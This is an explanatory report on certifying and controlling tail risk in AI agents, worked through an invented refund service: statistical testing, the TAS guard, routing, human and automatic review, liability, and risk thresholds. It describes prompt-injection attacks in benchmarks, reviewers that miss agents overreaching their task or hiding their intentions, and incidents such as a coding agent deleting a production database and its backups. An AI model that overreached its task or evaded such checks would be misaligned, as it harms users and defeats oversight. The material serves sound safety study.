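Fixed sequence testing needs a good order, which is hard to guess for 216 combinations of models, permissions and checks. Pareto Testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues introduced in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022), finds the order from data. It splits the test data in two. It uses the first part to find the Pareto front and sort its members from safest to riskiest, then uses the second to test them in that order until one fails. The deployer then picks the approved candidate that does best on the measures without a cap.

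Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried Pareto Testing on BERT, a language model from 2018, with 6,480 configurations for skipping parts of its computation, to save as much computation as possible while limiting the loss of accuracy. On five text classification tasks, Pareto Testing saved the most computation among the methods with a guarantee. Choosing the configuration that used the least computation while meeting the limit on the test data broke the limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time.

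A later paper, *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023), objects that Pareto Testing puts effort into finding the whole front and then tests only a small part of it. Rare harm causes a more serious problem. If the shop uses 300 runs of each pipeline to find the front and sees no $20,000 incident, A will seem to dominate B and D, as in the earlier example of a lucky test. The estimated front then contains only C and A. C passes the second stage and A fails, so the shop approves only C and never tests B or D. The guarantee still holds, but the shop loses ten points of success compared with B.

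The shop can choose a better testing order by using what it knows about the pipelines. If C and D can't reach other customers' records, the shop should test them first, regardless of the results of the 300 runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow testing to start at several points in the sequence, with δ divided among them, so that one failure doesn't end all the testing.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also prove that a random mix of approved configurations meets the same limits, because their limits apply to averages. The result doesn't hold in general for CVaR, as the example of the two pipelines with a CVaR of $400 showed, so the shop should treat each mix as a separate candidate. It does hold for the bound on the average excess over a fixed q. If every approved pipeline has passed the test with q = $200, any random mix of them also meets the $1,000 cap.

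### Guarantees for tail measures

Other methods work with VaR and CVaR directly. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) uses test runs to put a conservative bound on the whole distribution of losses, which gives simultaneous upper bounds on VaR, CVaR and similar measures. To compare several candidates, it divides the allowed error rate for the bounds by the number of candidates. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies such bounds to choosing among prompts for a language model, which is similar to choosing among pipelines.

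These bounds can be very cautious. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on medical images, photographs and online comments, using 200 examples to set each limit. The older methods with a firm guarantee kept CVaR below the cap in every trial, but by so much that the results were much less useful. A newer method, whose guarantee holds only for very large samples, met the cap in only 84% of trials. The paper's proposed method met it in 93% to 96% of trials and stayed much closer to it. However, this method assumes that losses never rise as the deployer turns up a single setting, which is reasonable for a confidence threshold but not for a choice among unrelated pipelines.

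### Certification for agents

Work on agents in 2026 has mostly used these methods to set a threshold within one pipeline. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) scores complete agent runs, finds the thresholds that keep risk below a limit, and picks the most useful one. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses Learn then Test with a fixed sequence to decide when a reasoning model can stop early. It falls back on full reasoning if no approved setting uses less computation. A shop could similarly choose a safe default, such as sending requests to staff, for when no pipeline passes.

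*CASEL* (2026) decides when an agent that uses tools may act without a further check. It tries K thresholds and accepts one if

observed harm rate + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted rate and n the number of test actions below the threshold. This is valid but too weak for rare harm. With 20 thresholds, δ = 5% and 1,000 actions, the second term is 5.5%, so the rule can't approve any limit below that, even if no harm occurred. For the same clean record, the exact calculation behind the 3/n rule, with δ divided by 20, gives a limit of 0.6%. A deployer who wants to certify a low rate of serious incidents should use a test designed for rare events.

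Repeated runs of the same task also weaken these guarantees. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that such runs make certificates for automatic judging too optimistic. The 10,000 runs behind each of the shop's approvals should therefore come from 10,000 different requests.

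## Changing the trade-off while the system runs

A deployer who picks one composition in advance treats every request the same way. A running system can instead use information about each request to route it to a different pipeline, refuse an action, retry more safely, or ask a person.

Suppose composition C fails only on the 20% of requests that involve gift cards, and the shop sends those to B. Even if B completes only half of them, overall success is 90%, the same as with B alone. Assuming losses in B are no more common on gift card requests, the CVaR is $159 instead of B's $596, because B handles only a fifth of the requests. The equal random split between B and C did worse on both measures, with 85% success and a CVaR of $338, because it assigned requests without regard to whether C could handle them.

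Other signs of danger appear only once an agent has started work, so some systems decide again before every action.

### A shared risk budget

A guard that checks each action separately can let through a series of moderately risky actions. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give the whole run a single risk budget instead. Their system, TAS, works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a call to the payment tool.
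2. TAS samples 200 possible outputs for that action from the agent's model.
3. It gives each output a cost. Fixed rules consider the type of tool, whether the action is reversible, whether it reaches outside the company and how much personal data it contains. A language model, GPT-5 mini, adds its own rating.
4. It takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5% of these costs, with the most weight on the very worst.
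5. It compares this tail score with what is left of the budget, which starts at 20.
6. If the score is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and TAS subtracts its actual cost. If the two are equal, the action goes ahead but the run then stops. If the score is higher, TAS returns the agent to its previous state, bars the action and asks for another. After about three failed attempts, it ends the run with a safe standard reply.

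Rolling back does not mean reversing a payment, because the check comes before the action takes effect.

The weights in step 4 are proportional to e^(k/200), where k is an output's rank from 1 (lowest cost) to 200 (highest cost). The tail score uses only ranks 190 to 200, and the largest of these eleven weights is 5% above the smallest. The score is therefore almost the same as CVaR with α = 0.05.

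Here is a short run by a refund agent, with invented costs:

| Proposed action | Tail score | Budget left | Decision | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.4 | 20 | Proceed | 0.4 |
| Pay the refund | 12.6 | 19.6 | Proceed | 6 |
| Email the customer, with order history attached | 27.7 | 13.6 | Roll back | – |
| Send a standard email instead | 2 | 13.6 | Proceed | 2 |

For the payment, 192 of the 200 sampled outputs have a cost of 6. The other eight pay the wrong account and have a cost of 15. The worst eleven outputs, which are these eight and three with a cost of 6, have a weighted average cost of 12.6. If earlier actions had used 8 of the budget, TAS would have refused the payment.

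For the first email, 190 of the 200 outputs have a risk score of 4. The other ten include another customer's details and have a score of 30. The average is 5.3, so a guard that used the average would have let the email through. The tail score of 27.7 is about twice the remaining budget.

The check does not put a firm limit on the risk of the whole run. An action can pass even if it has an almost 5% chance of exceeding the remaining budget. Over ten actions, the chance of going over budget could reach almost 40% in the worst case. The samples can also miss rare harm. If an action causes a serious incident once in 200 times, as composition A does, there is a 37% chance that none of the 200 samples will include one.

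### What a budget of 20 means

The budget is in the scorer's own units, which don't correspond to dollars or any other measure of real damage. The rule-based part of the cost is

cost = risk level × operation × destination × personal data + tool name penalty

The risk level contributes 0.5 for a low-risk action and 12 for a critical one. Sending something multiplies this by 1.8, and an outside destination multiplies it by 1.8 again. The rules classify a tool called "send_email" as critical when it writes to an outside address, because its name contains two words from a list of dangerous terms. A refund confirmation would therefore score at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8, or 38.9, nearly twice the budget. The rules also give a $20 refund and a $20,000 refund the same score, because they don't include the amount of money. The language model's rating can correct such mistakes, but a shop would still need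 to adapt the scorer to its own losses and then choose a new budget.

Pan, Tian and colleagues tested budgets from 5 to 10,000 and tails from the worst 1% of outputs to the worst 75%. A larger budget or a wider tail let the agent complete more tasks but also let more attacks succeed. They judged a budget of about 20 and a tail of 5% to be a good compromise. They chose these settings using the same kind of attack as in their main results, so those results may be slightly too optimistic.

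### How TAS compares with other guards

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email while an attacker tries to divert them through the material they read. These are the results with GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced:

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 76.91% |
| Progent | 6.13% | 76.92% |
| DRIFT | 5.09% | 41.53% |
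| Firewall | 4.86% | 64.34% |
| AgentSentinel | 4.41% | 14.59% |
| GuardAgent | 1.41% | 50.04% |
| TAS | 1.36% | 76.43% |

Only TAS and Progent are on the Pareto front. GuardAgent stopped about as many attacks as TAS, but the agent's task completion rate was 26 points lower. AgentSentinel made the agent almost useless and still let through three times as many attacks as TAS did.

TAS did much less well on Agent Security Bench, which tests several kinds of attack. With GPT-5.2, it lowered the success rate of direct prompt injections, which put the attacker's instructions in the request itself, from 69.80% without a guard to 48.40%. For indirect injections, the rate fell from 63.15% to 42.25%. The agent's success on ordinary tasks did not fall, but a shop can't rely on TAS as its main protection from fraud when nearly half of direct attacks still succeed.

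The prompt for the language model that rates each action has an optional field for the attacker's goal, which a real deployer would not know. If the experiments used this field, TAS would probably do worse in practice.

The reported false alarm rates are not much use either, because they count every failed task as a false alarm: the rate is 100% minus the share of tasks completed. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, TAS has a rate of 36.68%, the lowest of any guard, but by this measure even an agent with no guard has a false alarm rate of 43.26%.

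To find out whether the tail measure matters, Pan, Tian and colleagues replaced it with an overall average. Direct attacks on GPT-5.2 then succeeded 77.75% of the time, compared with 48.40% for the full system. This isn't a fair test of the two measures, because the average is normally lower than the tail score and so blocks fewer actions with the same budget. The paper reports no version with a smaller budget to compensate.

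The averaged version also did worse than no guard, as did a version with no budget limit (81.25%). A guard that never blocks anything should do about as well as no guard, so the versions probably differed in some other way too. The email example is a better argument for the tail measure than this experiment is.

TAS uses 2.34 times as much computation as an unguarded agent, mainly because of the sampling. Random errors in 10% of the scores hardly affected attack success but lowered task completion from 63.6% to 59.4%, averaged over four models. A scorer that consistently misjudges one kind of action could do more harm than random errors.

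### Handing difficult steps to a larger model

A running system can also save money by using a small model for most steps and a larger one for the difficult steps. *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) trains a router to decide when to switch. At each step, the small model proposes five actions and a simple program scores them. The router is a small neural network that estimates the probability q that the small model will fail the task if it continues. Its 15 inputs include these scores, the small model's uncertainty and the length of the run so far.

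Suppose a step costs c_S with the small model and c_L with the larger one, and a failure that the router could have prevented costs κ. Continuing with the small model has an expected cost of c_S + κq, so the router should switch when

q ≥ (c_L − c_S) / κ

For example, if the costs are 1 and 50, as in the experiments, and κ is 200, the router switches when the chance of failure reaches 24.5%.

Hemadri and colleagues trained the router by replaying tasks with disturbances such as broken tools, missing output and misleading text. They labelled every step of a failed run as one where the small model needed help. Training minimises the average cost while limiting CVaR, here the average cost in the worst 20% of disturbed runs. This discourages routers that have a low average cost but fail badly under certain disturbances.

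They tested the router on Python problems (HumanEval+), simulated household tasks (TextWorld) and command-line work (TerminalBench). The table shows average success for four small models and, in brackets, the share of steps that went to the larger model.

| Method | HumanEval+ | TextWorld | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 91.9% (0%) | 64.6% (0%) | 81.1% (0%) |
| R2V | 94.3% (0.6%) | 98.2% (41.7%) | 93.3% (33.9%) |
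| Hand-written routing rules | 97.4% (26.6%) | 98.4% (99.9%) | 95.0% (66.0%) |
| Larger model only | 98.8% (100%) | 98.7% (100%) | 98.1% (100%) |

R2V nearly matched the larger model on TextWorld with fewer than half of the calls. On TerminalBench it failed more than three times as often as the larger model, but that result comes from only about 14 test tasks.

The benefit of the CVaR limit is less clear. Tightening the limit from 0.15 to 0.10 raised success from 95.3% to 97.8% and the share of steps going to the larger model from 21% to 27%. But with the limit at 0.10, the results were almost the same whether CVaR covered the worst 5% of runs or the worst 50%. A limit on something close to the average might therefore have worked just as well.

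Hemadri and colleagues evaluated the router on recorded runs, which leaves open whether switching to a larger model halfway through can save a task. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) provides some evidence that it can. On its coding tasks, a cheap model scored 85% alone and an expensive one 95%. Switching to the expensive model late in the run scored 94%, at less than half the cost of using it throughout. Late switches worked less well for writing text from data, where they recovered 74% of the quality gap, compared with 96% for early switches.

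R2V's loss penalizes failed tasks and the price of model calls but not damage, so the router would learn not to intervene when an agent does harm while completing its task. To use this method against tail risk, the shop would have to train the router on runs with harmful outcomes, which are rare.

### When a person's approval is worth its cost

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes asking a person as a choice between the cost of a possible error and the cost of human labour. A review also helps only if the reviewer notices the error. If p is the chance of a mistake, L the loss it would cause, r the share of mistakes the reviewer catches and h the cost of a review, asking is worthwhile when

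p × r × L > h

Suppose a review costs the shop $4 and a mistake costs $200. With a perfect reviewer, the shop should ask for a review whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the threshold rises to about 15%.

The 13.6% figure comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. At some point, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, but the decline over a session is still worrying.

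Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests, and suggests that many do so by reflex. This is weaker evidence, because most requests are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, for example, approves about 99% of the actions it checks.

The quality of an approval request makes a big difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's actions. In one example, the agent is about to send a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from data the user said not to share. An ordinary request shows only the final step.

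| Information shown | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| User's instructions and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, linked to the likely consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it around consequences is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows could easily be zero. Half the actions were harmful, so these reviewers probably paid more attention than someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand.

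Applying these results to composition A shows why a shop shouldn't ask for approval for everything. The table is based on the assumptions that a refused harmless request fails and that the reviewer doesn't affect the $200 losses.

| Version of A | Task success | CVaR (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 95% | $2,100 |
| Short description, every request | 87.1% | $1,200 |
| Linked evidence, every request | 81.5% | $584 |
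| Linked evidence, riskiest 5% of requests | 94.3% | $584 |

With linked evidence for every request, A has lower success and higher risk than D, and reviewing a thousand requests would take over nine hours. If the shop can identify a 5% subset of requests that contains every potential $20,000 incident, the reviews take less than half an hour per thousand requests and A becomes better than B on both measures. The shop could do this by requiring approval whenever the agent opens records beyond the order in question. This is more reliable than relying on the agent to say when it is unsure, since most of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested had uninformative confidence ratings.

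*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action is reversible, so that users don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky. Poor approval requests also lead people to stop reviewing. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these reports, users had set the agent to run without asking.

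### Automatic review before human review

An automatic reviewer can approve harmless actions, which leaves people fewer decisions to make. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. The reviewer, a separate agent, checked the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of these cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas without the reviewer it would have had to ask about all 720.

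In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer caught 90.3% of cases where an agent went too far in pursuing its task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes mislead the reviewer, and that it would not reliably catch a model hiding its intentions.

Anthropic has a similar system, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that with this system, its agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If the system blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, it goes back to asking for manual approval.

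A human check on top of the automatic one would have added little in that experiment. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. People and software therefore tended to miss the same commands, so multiplying their miss rates would underestimate the shop's remaining risk.

People may also approve an action after software has correctly flagged it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model referred only ten actions to the user, including all seven, and people blocked 53.9% of the seven. The filter therefore saved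 each person eight decisions with little apparent loss of protection, but users still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions it flagged.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and blocked only about 40%. They mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so approving them wasn't always a mistake.

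### Taking over from an agent in customer service

In a refund service, a person may have to take over the whole conversation, and when they do so matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Roughly half of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while the others handled all their chats themselves.

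The agent shortened the average chat and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers gave much lower ratings to the chats it was eligible to handle. Human takeovers preserved quality when the agent had hit a technical problem it couldn't solve. They worked less well when software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, and in those cases the workers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Workers who stepped in early on their own judgment did better.

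Agents have improved greatly since 2024, but frustrated customers are probably just as hard to win back. A shop should therefore hand the case over when the agent first gets stuck instead of waiting for a complaint. This may be technically feasible. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested an agent that sorts customers' cases and found that over 90% of its handoffs were necessary and that it made over 90% of the necessary handoffs.

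### Why changes make test results out of date

Test results apply only to the system that was tested. A new model may be more or less likely to make each mistake, a new prompt can change which tools the agent prefers, and a new tool can make a new kind of harm possible. Changes outside the agent can also invalidate the results. Pan, Hong and Xie give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, presents it as current and leads a technician to make a mistake, although no single component appears to have failed.

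Run-time controls add more parts that can go out of date. R2V's router learns from the failures of one particular small model, so its estimates may be wrong for another. In TAS, a new version of the scoring model could score the same actions higher or lower, which would make a budget of 20 stricter or looser. If the shop lowers the threshold for asking a person, its reviewers will see more requests and may pay less attention to each.

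An improvement can also introduce new failures. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's automatic check, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. On new attacks, the stronger version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would miss about 78, including 18 that the old one would have caught. A company that relied on its old test results would wrongly believe it was safe from those 18.

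A shop can catch some of these problems with little effort by keeping a collection of past incidents and attacks and rerunning it after every change. But passing familiar cases is weak evidence that the system will handle new ones, so the shop would still have to repeat its 3,000 clean runs. With monthly model updates, that comes to 36,000 runs a year.

The shop can reduce this burden by putting its most important limits outside the model. If software prevents C from opening customer records unrelated to the current order, that limit still holds when the model changes. The shop needs to recheck it only when it changes the permissions, the tools or the software that enforces them.

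## Where to set the acceptable level of risk

Every rule for weighing success against risk requires someone to choose a number, such as a cap on CVaR, and CVaR itself depends on the risk level α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that no field that uses CVaR seems to have a generally accepted procedure for choosing α. Practitioners usually follow a regulation or compare results at several values. In energy applications, for example, they often try values from 1% to 10%.

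The choice of risk level can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained small language models to avoid harmful replies and scored the replies for harmlessness. A model trained to improve the worst 10% of its replies averaged 8.48 on the worst 20%, while one trained to improve the worst 90% averaged 5.57. The gap was much smaller on the worst 80% of replies, where the models averaged 9.14 and 8.74 respectively.

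For the refund service, changing α can change which pipeline the shop deploys:

| α | CVaR of A | B | C | D | Highest success with CVaR ≤ $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,050 | $318 | $20 | $200 | B |
| 5% | $2,100 | $596 | $40 | $400 | B |
| 1% | $10,100 | $2,180 | $200 | $400 | D |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $200 | $400 | D |

The shop should choose an α between 0.1% and 6%. None of the four pipelines loses money in more than 6% of runs, so for any α above 6%, CVaR is the mean loss divided by α and ranks the pipelines as the mean does. At 0.1%, A and B have the same CVaR. The shop still needs a reason for the cap.

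### Costs and benefits

In economic terms, the acceptable level of risk depends on the value of a completed task, v. Switching from C to B raises the success rate by ten percentage points and the mean loss by $29.80, so it is worthwhile when 0.10 × v exceeds $29.80, or when v is above $298. Switching from B to A raises the success rate by only five points and the mean loss by another $73.20, so it is worthwhile when v is above $1,464.

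Few refund requests are worth that much. If the only benefit of a completed request is $15 of saved staff time, C earns the shop $10 per request, while D loses $7.25, B loses $18.30 and A loses $90.75. The shop would then do better to leave refunds to its staff than to deploy A, B or D. A cap on CVaR would not show this, because B meets a $1,000 cap whatever a completed task is worth.

The break-even values depend heavily on the probability and cost of the $20,000 incident:

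| Assumption | C is best | D is best | B is best | A is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | Below $298 | Never | $298–$1,464 | Above $1,464 |
| A's incident rate is 0.25%, not 0.5% | Below $298 | Never | $298–$464 | Above $464 |
| A's incident rate is 1% | Below $298 | Never | $298–$3,464 | Above $3,464 |
| B's incident rate is 0.2%, not 0.1% | Below $360 | $360–$636 | $636–$1,064 | Above $1,064 |
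| Each incident costs $40,000 | Below $360 | $360–$636 | $636–$3,064 | Above $3,064 |

A test of ordinary size would leave the shop with a much wider range than this. After 300 runs of A without an incident, the 3/n rule gives a range of zero to 1% for the incident rate. A would be the best choice for any task worth more than $20 if the true rate were zero, but only for tasks worth more than $3,464 if it were 1%. Cost-benefit analysis is still useful, because a shop whose requests are worth $15 can reject A whatever the true rate is.

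### Volume and ruin

At 10,000 requests a month, B causes about ten $20,000 incidents and A causes about fifty. Average monthly losses are $20,000 for C, $200,000 for D, $318,000 for B and $1.05 million for A.

If requests are independent, these totals are fairly steady. In about 97% of months, B would have between 4 and 17 incidents and lose roughly $200,000 to $460,000. In the worst 5% of months, it would lose an average of about $460,000, or $46 per request. That is far below its CVaR of $596 for a single request, because bad and good requests average out within a month. A company that can easily pay for a bad month can therefore set its budget from the mean loss, with a modest reserve.

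This reasoning fails when one fault affects many requests. Suppose all of B's incidents come from a faulty update that causes 1,000 incidents in one month out of a hundred, with none in the other 99. B still averages ten incidents a month, and its mean loss and CVaR per request are unchanged. But the bad month costs about $20 million, and the chance of at least one such month in five years is 45%. The average loss in the worst 5% of months rises from $460,000 to about $4.1 million. Because every request to an AI service may go through the same model, prompt and tools, a deployer should calculate CVaR for whole months as well as for single requests.

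Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss could close the business, because a bankrupt shop has no later months in which to recover. Suppose one request in a million leads to a loss the shop could not survive. At 120,000 requests a year, the chance of ruin is about 11% in one year and 45% in five. To keep the five-year chance below 1%, the rate must be below about one in 60 million. Showing this would take about 180 million test runs without such a loss, so the shop has to rely on limits outside the model, such as a bank account that holds only one day's refunds.

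Irreversible harm calls for similar caution. Mills (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks* that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. If the company had kept a backup that the agent couldn't reach, it might have lost only a day's work. Making an action reversible can therefore lower the risk without making the agent more reliable.

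### Who bears the harm

A loss figure based on the shop's accounts omits other people's losses. Suppose each records incident costs the shop $20,000 and its customers another $30,000 in fraud and wasted time. Including the customers' losses raises B's CVaR from $596 to $1,196. This exceeds a cap of $1,000, so D becomes the best permitted choice.

The shop's accounts can also make a cautious pipeline look better than it is. If an agent wrongly refuses a $100 refund, the customer loses $100 and the shop keeps it. C fails on 20% of requests. If one in ten of those failures is such a refusal, customers lose an average of $2 per request, the same as the shop's own mean loss with C. For A, the same calculation gives $0.50.

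Liability law can make a company pay for some of the harm it does to others. Under the negligence formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. Replacing A with B reduces the expected cost of serious incidents by $80 per request. For requests worth $50, the change costs the shop $9.30 per request, made up of $2.50 in lost success and $6.80 in extra mistaken payouts. If customers would bear the $80, the formula clearly favours B. Courts don't apply it mechanically, but a company that knew of a cheap, safer alternative and rejected it would have a weak defence.

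Companies are also unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small and the decision does not bind other courts, but a company that deploys a refund agent could face a very similar case.

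New European product liability rules cover software and apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, property damage or loss of data can claim compensation for a defective product without proving carelessness. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own, so these rules would rarely help the shop's customers, who would have to rely on contract, consumer and data protection law.

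Insurance can turn a rare large loss into a regular cost. If an insurer covers all but the first $1,000 of the loss from each of B's serious incidents and charges 50% more than it expects to pay out, the premium is 0.001 × $19,000 × 1.5, or $28.50 per request. B's mean cost rises from $31.80 to $41.30, but its CVaR falls from $596 to about $245, premium included. B would then meet a cap of $500 but would still expose customer records about ten times a month. A shop that wants its cap to protect customers should calculate CVaR without insurance.

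Shared faults are a problem for insurers too, because one bad model update could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, so a deployer's existing policy may not cover an agent. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors.

### Targets from other industries

Engineers have set numerical limits on dangerous failures for decades. One widely used system, the safety integrity level (SIL), applies to protective functions such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency. For functions that operate only occasionally, the level depends on how often they fail when needed:

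| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

To choose a level, engineers divide the rate of accidents they can tolerate by the rate they would expect without the protection. Without a check on its actions, A would cause about 600 serious incidents a year. If the shop could tolerate twelve, the check could let through no more than 2% of these incidents, which corresponds to SIL 1. If it could tolerate only one, the check could let through no more than 0.17%, which corresponds to SIL 2. In the tests described earlier, OpenAI's automatic reviewer missed 9.7% of the cases where an agent went too far, and Anthropic's missed 11% of dangerous commands. Both rates are close to 10%, the limit for SIL 1, which is the weakest level.

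The comparison is loose because a SIL also requires a disciplined design process, and because an AI system, unlike a gas valve, can face fraudsters who search for the one request in ten that it will miss.

Aviation regulators based their target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours on past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one system-caused accident per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, so each failure could occur at most once per billion hours.

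The shop could copy the method instead of the number. Suppose its staff expose customer records once in 100,000 requests. If the shop wants an agent to be no worse than a person, B fails because it exposes records 100 times as often. If an agent could expose records in five ways, each would get a limit of one in 500,000. But a human baseline can be hard to establish. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the agency's framework for managing AI risk, attributes this to differences in which tasks people and AI systems do and how they do them.

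Aircraft designers meet such strict targets partly through backups. If two independent systems each fail once in about 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Two copies of one language model fail together far too often for this to work. Aircraft designs also stay much the same for years, while a supplier may replace a model every few months.

Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" test, which comes from a 1949 case about a coal mine, requires an employer to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This gives safety more weight than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. If the shop accepted extra risk only when the benefit was at least three times the expected loss, every break-even value would triple. It would need requests worth $894 to prefer B to C, and $4,392 to prefer A to B. The test doesn't specify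 a factor, so somebody still has to choose one. It is also usually applied to injury and death, where a strong bias towards safety is easier to defend than it is for mistaken payouts.

According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a Princeton filing argued that AI agents in critical infrastructure need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. At 10,000 tasks a month, that allows between ten failures a month and one every ten months. A reliability target means little until somebody defines failure. None of the shop's pipelines comes close to 99.9% if every uncompleted task counts as a failure, but B just reaches it if only serious incidents count.

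### Whose attitude to risk counts

People differ in how much risk they will accept, although most are at least moderately cautious. An agent acting for someone could follow that person's attitude to risk or a fixed one chosen by a company.

On the proxy model, an agent represents its user and should take the risks the user would take. The main argument for this model is that it respects the user's own values. If a friend bets your savings without asking, you may have a complaint even if the bet wins. A cautious user could likewise object to an agent that gambled on their behalf, whatever the result.

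The alternative is to treat an agent as an off-the-shelf tool, like a power saw with a guard that the buyer can't remove. The developer or deployer sets the agent's attitude to risk, perhaps offering a few settings, and people decide whether to use it. A company can test a few settings thoroughly and take responsibility for them. An agent that copied each user's attitude to risk would copy reckless ones too, and after an accident it could be unclear whether the user or the developer was to blame.

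The proxy model also needs to know each user's attitude to risk, which is hard to measure. People's behavior is a better guide to this attitude than what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. Their general descriptions of themselves are more reliable than their choices between lotteries, but too coarse to determine a value of α. Sorting users into a few classes, such as cautious and standard, may therefore work better than trying to match each person.

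In the refund service, the strongest reason to prefer the tool model is that the risk often falls on someone other than the customer who accepts it. A customer in a hurry might accept a small chance of a data leak that could expose other customers' records, so the shop should set the limit on that risk itself. It could still let customers choose when they alone bear the risk, for example between an instant decision by an agent and a more reliable one by a person two days later.

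Liu and colleagues' method could support a compromise. They trained a single model whose α the user can change without retraining. At levels of α not used in training, it did about as well on the harmfulness test as separate models trained for each level. For high-stakes uses, they recommend that deployers log each choice of α and restrict users to a range that has passed testing. Their evidence comes from single replies by models with at most eight billion parameters, so it does not show that the method would work for agents that move money.

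### What laws and official guidance require

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to judge whether risk is acceptable but doesn't set an acceptable level. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and add controls for the risks they can't eliminate. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand.

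A strict reading of "technically feasible" would lead to absurd results, because an agent that refuses every request is feasible and nearly harmless. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the law was being negotiated, called the Commission's original approach unworkable and argued for considering reasonableness, costs and benefits. The final text partly does this by covering only risks that providers can reasonably reduce and calling for an appropriate balance in how they carry out the requirements. But it has no explicit cost-benefit test, so two providers with the same evidence could still reach different conclusions.

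The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the law's list of high-risk uses, such as certain uses in hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the law's rules on regulated products. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. An ordinary refund agent probably won't count as high-risk, but the shop could still adopt the rule about setting thresholds before testing.

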